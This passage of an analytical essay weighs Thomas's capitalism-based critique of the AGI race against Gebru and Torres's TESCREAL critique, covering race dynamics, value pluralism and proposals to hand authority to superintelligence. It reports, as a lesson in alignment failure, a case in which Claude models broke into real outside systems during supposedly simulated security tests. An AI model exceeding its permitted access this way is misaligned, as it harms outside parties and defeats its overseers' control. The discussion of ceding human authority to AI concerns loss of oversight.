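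Thomas also blames competition for haste, and safety researchers agree with him on this point. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman model how this happens in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety builds the AI first, and then avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level. Suppose that a team with a skill of 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.9, which gives it a value of −0.1. A rival with a skill of 0.5 can win by choosing any safety level below 0.6, and the chance of disaster then rises from 10 per cent to more than 40 per cent. Adding teams or increasing the enmity between them can make disaster more likely.

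The model does not include profit. A team may cut corners just because it thinks a rival's victory would be terrible, and states can race for that reason as easily as companies can. The Soviet Union raced the United States to build nuclear weapons without a private arms industry. Thomas mentions competition between states, but such competition makes it doubtful that ending capitalism would end the race.

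Inside the AI companies, many people describe the pressure as Thomas does. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees asked the US government for a way to slow AI down (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Their statement referred to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Amodei accepts that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom, but believes that Anthropic can also start a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy its safety practices so as not to lose recruits and customers. He admits that this plan works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

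Competition law may make slowing down harder. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their allegation that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down alone, which the employees said competition discourages. If they win, the law will forbid the sort of agreement between companies that could end a race, which would illustrate Thomas's argument well. But as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes, the plaintiffs don't object to companies asking the government for regulation. A law that bound every company would remove much of the penalty for caution without "a complete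 rethink of social structures", which Thomas considers necessary.

### Whose values should AI follow?

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals or values people intend it to have. Thomas believes alignment must fail because "there are no universally agreed human values to align to".

This runs together two problems. One is getting a system to do what its user or developer wants, which people can fail at even when they agree about values. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an example. Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests that were supposed to be simulations, after a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. People can recognize this as a failure and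 try to prevent another without a theory of universal human values.

The other problem is deciding which goals a powerful system should have when people disagree, and Thomas's argument does apply to that. The philosopher Iason Gabriel offered an answer in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). Gabriel looks for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than for the one true morality. People might start from what many traditions already share, such as support for human rights. They might also choose principles without knowing what position they will hold in society, or combine their views by voting or other methods. Democracies already make laws for people who disagree about how to live, so a lack of universal values doesn't make the task hopeless.

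Later researchers have tried to build disagreement into AI systems. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Sorensen and colleagues describe models that give a range of reasonable answers, models that users can steer towards a particular outlook, and models whose answers are distributed like those of a given population. They also warn that standard alignment methods may narrow the range of views in a model's answers, which is close to Thomas's worry about conformity.

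Thomas could answer that people also disagree about which procedures are fair, and that the companies choose which ones to use. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot. It was a serious attempt to consult the public, but most of the world had no say, and Anthropic could still ignore the result. The problem is more about power than philosophy. A perfectly aligned AI could still serve its owner at everyone else's expense, and Thomas's argument would be stronger if it began with this problem.

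### The benevolent dictator

Thomas doubts that even a well-meaning superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human abilities, would be good for people. It would have to restrict what people could do to keep the world stable, since they would have the technology to cause enormous harm. He thinks transhumanists usually rely on an imagined "benevolent dictator" of this kind to get from an unjust present to a distant utopia. The main example is Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay about how competition forces people to sacrifice what they value. Alexander hopes for a superintelligence on humanity's side that could permanently suppress all competition. Thomas detects "a fascist undertone" in such hopes. "Authoritarian" seems the better word. The account of fascism that Thomas takes from Dan McQuillan, a critic of AI, centres on excluding some people, whereas Alexander wants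 the ruler to respect humans.

A dispute in November 2026 showed that this hope extends beyond online essays. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. An old company slide disclosed in litigation described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, called the expectation of a handover "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, but added that people don't always think a handover would be good.

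But industry leaders publicly reject the idea. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei said it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and insisted that AI remain subject to democratic processes. Castro reports that Amodei distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it finish a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

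That distinction answers some of what Mills reported. A hospital that lets an AI choose drug doses hasn't appointed a dictator, as long as people can inspect the AI's decisions and take the job back. But the distinction doesn't cover every case. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described one possible future economy in which AI systems would distribute resources according to what they thought was worth rewarding in humans. Deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, even if, as Amodei suggested, the AI's judgments derived from human values.

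Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", because they praise human control while building much the same products. Thomas could make the same criticism of the whole industry. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears that people will stop understanding the financial and political systems that run their lives. This is closer to Thomas's argument about bureaucracy, in which officials accept an AI's decisions because nobody can follow its reasoning. Control could then pass to AI even if everyone publicly opposed handing it over.

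### What Thomas thought AI could do

In the 2024 book, Thomas wrote that current AI systems were not capable enough to pose a direct existential threat. In support, Thomas quoted Emily Bender and colleagues, who described a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms", and McQuillan, who wrote that "There's no actual intelligence in artificial intelligence". Thomas also argued that the systems only seem intelligent because of the enormous amount of human work that goes into them, and that their errors show a lack of understanding.

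The judgment about the systems of 2024 may well have been right, but the reasons for it are now less convincing. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of efficient computation open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). VandeHei and Allen report that unreleased Claude models found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute described two OpenAI models that broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help.

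None of this proves that AI could destroy humanity. The simulated network had no active defenders, a setup error gave the models extra access, and the attack on encryption would need an impractical amount of computing power. But these results make it unreasonable to dismiss the danger as hype about a machine that strings words together. Even if the models understand nothing, a company would still be harmed if one of them broke into its network.

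Thomas's claims about underpaid labellers, unlicensed data, competition and private profit still hold, since none of them depends on AI being stupid. His fear that machines will leave most people without work that anyone needs does require AI to be very capable. By September 2026, Claude was writing more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's code, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). That makes Thomas's fear for workers more plausible than in 2024, and McQuillan's view of AI much less plausible.

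## How Thomas's critique compares with Gebru and Torres's

Thomas mainly blames the economy for the way companies pursue AGI. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres blame a family of ideas they named TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect AI to improve itself until it far exceeds people. Modern cosmists, led by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, want to settle space and re-engineer the universe. Rationalists belong to a community Eliezer Yudkowsky founded to improve how people reason.

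Gebru and Torres created the acronym TESCREAL to save words. At Truthdig's 2023 event *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explained that while writing a paper about ideologies in AI, they and Gebru kept having to list the same movements after the same people's names, including most of the movements after Bostrom's. Torres, a former longtermist, calls transhumanism the "backbone" of the bundle and thinks longtermism combines the bundle's themes into one view of the future.

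### The eugenics charge and the engineering argument

In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published in the journal First Monday in 2024, Gebru and Torres argue that the drive to build AGI is rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century. Jaiswal (2025) summarizes the history they give in a piece with the same title. The first wave of eugenicists tried to improve the population over generations by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. The second wave emerged in the 1990s, after genetic engineering had made it conceivable to improve people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres place the whole TESCREAL bundle of movements in this second wave. They say these movements share ancestors and members, expect either utopia or apocalypse, hold many of the old discriminatory attitudes, and have the support of some very rich people.

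Julian Huxley connects the two waves. According to Globaia's digest of the paper, he developed transhumanism while president of the British Eugenics Society, from 1959 to 1962. Huxley was using the word by 1951, so the dates are slightly off, but he was plainly both a eugenicist and a transhumanist. The link to AI is Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI in a 2007 book. Gebru told the Truthdig audience that she had expected a subtle connection with eugenics and was surprised to find a "direct" one, because Goertzel wanted AGI in order to create posthumans.

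This is good evidence about Goertzel, but people can adopt a goal without adopting the reasons of whoever named it. Gebru and Torres accept that many people working on AGI don't share these beliefs, though they still think the beliefs drive the race. The philosopher Seth Lazar calls their account "highly polemical" and says it ignores other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied in 2026 that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", but that doesn't answer the historical objection. In the 1950s, decades before anyone called themselves an Extropian, AI researchers already hoped to match human intelligence.

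Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on this history. A program that looks for fractures in X-rays has a defined job, so its makers can test it on X-rays that doctors have already read and count its mistakes. Nobody can do the same for a system that is supposed to do anything, because nobody knows everything people will ask of it. In their abstract, they conclude that such systems "cannot be appropriately tested for safety". They want researchers to build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead.

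The Claude models that broke into real companies during a security test illustrate the problem well. Evaluators can check a general model for particular dangers, but only those somebody has thought of. This argument doesn't depend on Huxley's interest in eugenics. Acting on it would mean losing the help general models give with jobs for which nobody would build a separate system.

Gebru and Torres have kept up the eugenics charge. In April 2025 they joined Anita Say Chan, who wrote *Predatory Data*, at the research institute Data & Society's event on the revival of eugenics in big tech and how to resist it.

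### What Thomas takes from Torres

Torres endorsed Thomas's book, and Thomas thanks Torres in it for responding to the work. Thomas adopts the acronym and cites Torres throughout the pages on longtermism, including for the distinction between moderate and radical longtermists and the origins of Bostrom's field. Thomas also takes some quotations secondhand from Torres, such as one from longtermists who fear their community has become a "full grown apocalypse cult".

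Agreement between Thomas and Torres about longtermists is therefore weak corroboration. If Torres has misread a text or exaggerated a trend, Thomas is likely to repeat the mistake. For example, Thomas quotes Torres on Carrick Flynn's 2022 congressional campaign as a sign of longtermism's growing power. Sam Bankman-Fried backed the campaign with more than $11 million, but Flynn lost the primary.

Thomas's argument about capitalism draws much less on Torres's work. Thomas had already made it in the 2022 thesis, a year before Gebru and Torres proposed the acronym TESCREAL. But Torres was attacking longtermism in print by 2021, and Thomas's book also draws heavily on that early work.

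The most damaging item that Thomas takes from Torres is an email that Bostrom sent to the Extropians' mailing list in the 1990s. According to Thomas, Bostrom used a racial slur in the email and said he believed that Black people are "more stupid than whites". When Bostrom learned that Torres had found it, he published an apology in which he repudiated the email and called the use of the slur "repulsive". He also raised the question of whether genes contribute to differences in cognitive ability between groups, but said only that it was outside his expertise and of no particular interest to him. Thomas objects that Bostrom did not reject the racist claim itself.

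That is a fair criticism of the apology, but we can learn little about longtermism from it, since someone can care about future people and reject everything in the email. Torres has wider evidence, including leading longtermists' approving citations of Charles Murray, a writer on race and IQ. But Torres describes their first article for Truthdig as a catalogue of "some of the more egregious and shocking instances", so it can't show how common such views are.

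Thomas does add to the eugenics charge. Transhumanists say they would leave enhancement to individual choice, which is why some people call their programme "liberal eugenics". Torres believes the programme would restrict freedom in practice, but did not explain why at the Truthdig event. Thomas offers a reason, arguing that competition undermines the right to refuse enhancement. This argument doesn't require transhumanists to have bad motives or eugenicist ancestors.

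### An economy or a lineage

Gebru and Torres worked mainly as historians of ideas. They read leading figures' writings, traced money and connections through investigative reporting, and used scholarship on eugenics. Gebru also drew on her knowledge of how engineers build and test AI. Thomas starts from critical theory and asks what capitalism tends to do to any powerful technology. His argument is harder to disprove than theirs, because he can treat a company that behaves well as a temporary exception. Gebru and Torres make claims about the beliefs of the people who fund AGI, and one can check whether those people hold the beliefs and act on them.

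If everyone at the AI companies lost interest in immortality and space, Thomas's argument implies that little would change, because a model that can do many jobs will sell to many customers. On Gebru and Torres's account, the pursuit of AGI would lose much of its purpose. The industry of 2026, with its stock market listings and paying subscribers, looks more like the one Thomas describes.

Ideas probably mattered more at the beginning. Gebru recalled that about a decade earlier, people who talked about superintelligence were on the fringe of AI, and many researchers laughed at them. By 2023, she said, they were at the forefront of its funding, and Anthropic had received hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruists. An investor who wanted a quick return had little reason to back AGI when it was a fringe project. It seems plausible that believers supplied the goal and some of the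 early money, and that profit then became reason enough to continue. Thomas could accept this history, and so could Gebru and Torres.

### Up wing and down wing

In the 2025 article, Thomas tries grouping these ideas differently. The futurist F.M. Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030, argued in *Upwingers* (1973) that left and right were both too resigned to the human condition, whereas "up wingers" would accept no limit as permanent. Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska later added an opposing "down wing" of cautious and environmentally minded people.

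Thomas follows Dan Zimmer in tracing both wings to cybernetics, the study of how machines and living things use information to regulate themselves. Up wingers took from it the idea that life is essentially information processing, so intelligence could be moved from the human body to something better. Down wingers took from it the idea that living things depend on one another in systems too complicated for anyone to master. In Zimmer's account, down wingers value wisdom, while up wingers value intelligence.

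Thomas sides with the down wing and links the up wing to authoritarian politics through three ideas, "Hierarchy, Exit and Scale". Hierarchy is the ranking of people, usually by intelligence. Exit is the wish of the rich to escape limits such as taxes and death while others live with the damage. Scale is the use of enormous futures to make present suffering look small, as in Bostrom's calculations.

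Neoreaction combines hierarchy with exit. Its main thinkers, Curtis Yarvin and Nick Land, would break up democratic states into private territories, each run by a chief executive or monarch. Yarvin once suggested turning a territory's unproductive residents into biodiesel, then proposed the "humane alternative" of locking them up alone for life with virtual reality. Thomas recognises the trolling in this but takes the contempt behind it seriously.

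Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible and dismisses existential risk. Its main founder, Guillaume Verdon, argues from thermodynamics that the universe favours civilisations that use ever more energy, so people should help this happen. Torres points out that this argument derives what people ought to do from how things are. Ageing is also a natural tendency, but transhumanists don't want to speed it up. The investor Marc Andreessen, who has adopted the e/acc label, lists "existential risk" among the enemies of progress, along with sustainability and tech ethics.

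Thomas's evidence that these ideas have reached the US government is uneven. Peter Thiel's financial support for Yarvin is a solid connection. Thomas's claim that Yarvin's slogan "Retire All Government Employees" seemingly inspired Elon Musk's cuts to the civil service is weaker, since American conservatives wanted a smaller government long before Yarvin. Thomas also quotes a memorandum, reportedly written by government whistleblowers, about a neoreactionary "capture" of federal infrastructure, but it is anonymous.

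Torres calls the quarrel between longtermists and e/acc a "family dispute", because both sides look forward to superintelligence and the settlement of space. Thomas agrees and adds that e/acc and neoreaction are "close cousins". These resemblances matter for understanding what sort of future Silicon Valley imagines, but they are much less useful to a legislator, because longtermists generally want governments to regulate AI and e/accs want them to keep out. Thomas ends the article by advising down wingers to reject the up/down framing, since questions about justice and power remain whichever wing prevails.

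### Catastrophe without the arithmetic

Gebru and Torres treat the AGI utopia and the AGI apocalypse as "two sides of the same coin". They argue that companies call themselves safety organisations while selling unsafe products, much as Thomas argues that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harm. But Torres takes extinction seriously, has written a history of the subject, and thinks technology is far more likely to cause human extinction than to prevent it. According to Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one.

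Thomas comes even closer to the longtermists' conclusion. The philosopher Theodor Adorno, writing after Auschwitz, said that progress today means "the prevention and avoidance of total catastrophe". Thomas adopts this as a guide to new technology, and it sounds much like Bostrom's advice to minimise existential risk. But Bostrom gives that advice to protect an enormous future, whereas Adorno wanted people to have no cause for fear.

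Thomas builds an alternative ethics on Adorno and critical posthumanism and calls it "Virtual Relational Anthropaporia". "Relational" refers to the critical posthumanist view that relations make people what they are. Thomas concludes from this that ethics should begin with compassion, so a drug that sharpened attention would count as an enhancement only if it helped people live better with others. "Anthropaporia" joins the Greek for "human" to "aporia", a contradiction with no way out. The contradiction, which comes from Adorno, is that people can't make progress without reason, but reason can always become a tool of domination. Thomas concludes that people should keep using reason while doubting their own certainty, and should concentrate on resisting what is clearly inhuman, because nobody knows what a perfect life would be.

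Thomas borrows the word "virtual" from the philosopher Rosi Braidotti, who uses it for what might yet come about. People today are connected to those who come later, because what they build affects which lives will be possible. On this view, duties to future beings come from that connection and don't grow with an estimate of how many there might be, and an imagined paradise can't excuse cruelty now.

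Thomas thinks compassion is not enough without humility. David Pearce, a transhumanist who wants to end the suffering of all sentient beings, has said that he would press a button that instantly destroyed all sentient life. Thomas sees this as the result of a compassionate person adding up all the suffering in the world and trusting the calculation.

These warnings are sensible but give little help with hard choices. For example, a gene therapy might spare thousands of children a disease but carry an unknown risk for their descendants. Under Thomas's ethics, doctors should be cautious and listen to the people affected, but they would have no guidance on how much risk was too much. In the 2025 article, Thomas concedes that critical posthumanists are better at describing than prescribing, and quotes Janina Loh, who considers "openness and vagueness" part of their agenda.

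Gebru and Torres propose building well-scoped AI systems, which engineers could start doing right away. But this would not change who owns AI, and a system with a clear purpose, such as one that rejects job applicants, can still do harm.

### Guilt by association

James Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, attacked the acronym in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They argue that it groups philosophies that contradict one another and presents them as the project of a Silicon Valley cabal. They want a left futurism that would correct the flaws in these philosophies. They returned to the subject on the podcast Bungacast, in *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025).

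Calling Gebru and Torres's argument a "conspiracy theory" is too strong, because they rely on published writings and known donations, and putting people in an unflattering category is not the same as alleging a secret plot. Torres does invite the charge by describing longtermists as "infiltrating" foreign policy circles, a phrase that Thomas quotes. Brennan answers that all social movements advise governments and raise money.

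Brennan also thinks the label is partly accurate. Yudkowsky wants AI research stopped and Andreessen wants it to go faster, but both assume that human minds aren't special and that AI will largely determine the future, much as Republicans and Democrats share assumptions that a medieval peasant would notice. But Brennan objects that Torres infers the beliefs of everyone in a debate from the assumptions behind it, when many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Some people do accept the label. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres (2023) noted that Andreessen's Twitter profile had included the word "TESCREAList".

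A separate problem with the eugenics charge, as the blog post *Against TESCREALISM* puts it, is that the same reasoning would make anyone with a eugenicist great-great-grandfather a eugenicist too. Gebru and Torres can reply that they also cite present attitudes, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* does discuss selecting embryos for intelligence. The charge then depends on those attitudes, and the historical links to eugenics add little support.

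Neither objection applies to Thomas's argument about capitalism, which doesn't depend on a shared ancestry or a united movement, and Thomas often stresses how much transhumanists disagree. The objections apply more to the pages on longtermism and neoreaction, where Thomas writes that problematic aspects of neoreaction's fascism are "present or at least nascent" throughout the TESCREAL bundle. Thomas cites a memo from the FTX court filings about buying the island nation of Nauru for a bunker as evidence that effective altruists share the taste for exit, but one memo connected with a bankrupt company can't establish what a whole movement wants.

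Brennan's objection to how Torres reads thought experiments also applies to Thomas. Philosophers invent repugnant cases to test principles, and Brennan says Torres reads them as plans. When a theory implies that longtermists should kill four people for a minuscule reduction in extinction risk, for example, many of them regard this as a paradox to be solved. Large effective altruist funders also divide their money between present and future people. Thomas similarly moves from Bostrom's arithmetic to what longtermists would do to the poor. Thomas also claims that 80,000 Hours encouraged "socially destructive work in the name of charity", whereas Brennan says the organisation has consistently advised against harmful jobs.

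But Brennan admits that rationalists and effective altruists are unusual in acting on some of their philosophy, and that the danger comes from this. They talk of "getting off the crazy train", which means they stop following an argument before it leads somewhere monstrous, but Brennan concedes that they can't say what principle tells them when to stop. Thomas could fairly reply that powerful people shouldn't have to rely on instinct to decide this.

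Brennan then considers Torres's alternatives. Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* accuses Yudkowsky of being willing to risk all-out nuclear war to prevent a dangerous AGI. Brennan replies that Yudkowsky was defending the enforcement of a hypothetical treaty, that governments have weighed such risks since 1945, and that Torres's own moratorium would also need some threat of force. Torres has also proposed slowing or completely halting technological innovation. For most of history, only about half of children lived to 15, compared with 96 per cent now. Brennan asks what would happen to premature babies in a society that had stopped trying to control nature.

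Thomas avoids most of this objection by refusing to give up technology. Brennan also complains that Torres never describes the society they want, and that criticism is harder for Thomas to avoid. Thomas agrees with Loh that a society run on critical posthumanist principles would look very different from today's West, but says little about how anyone would govern it.
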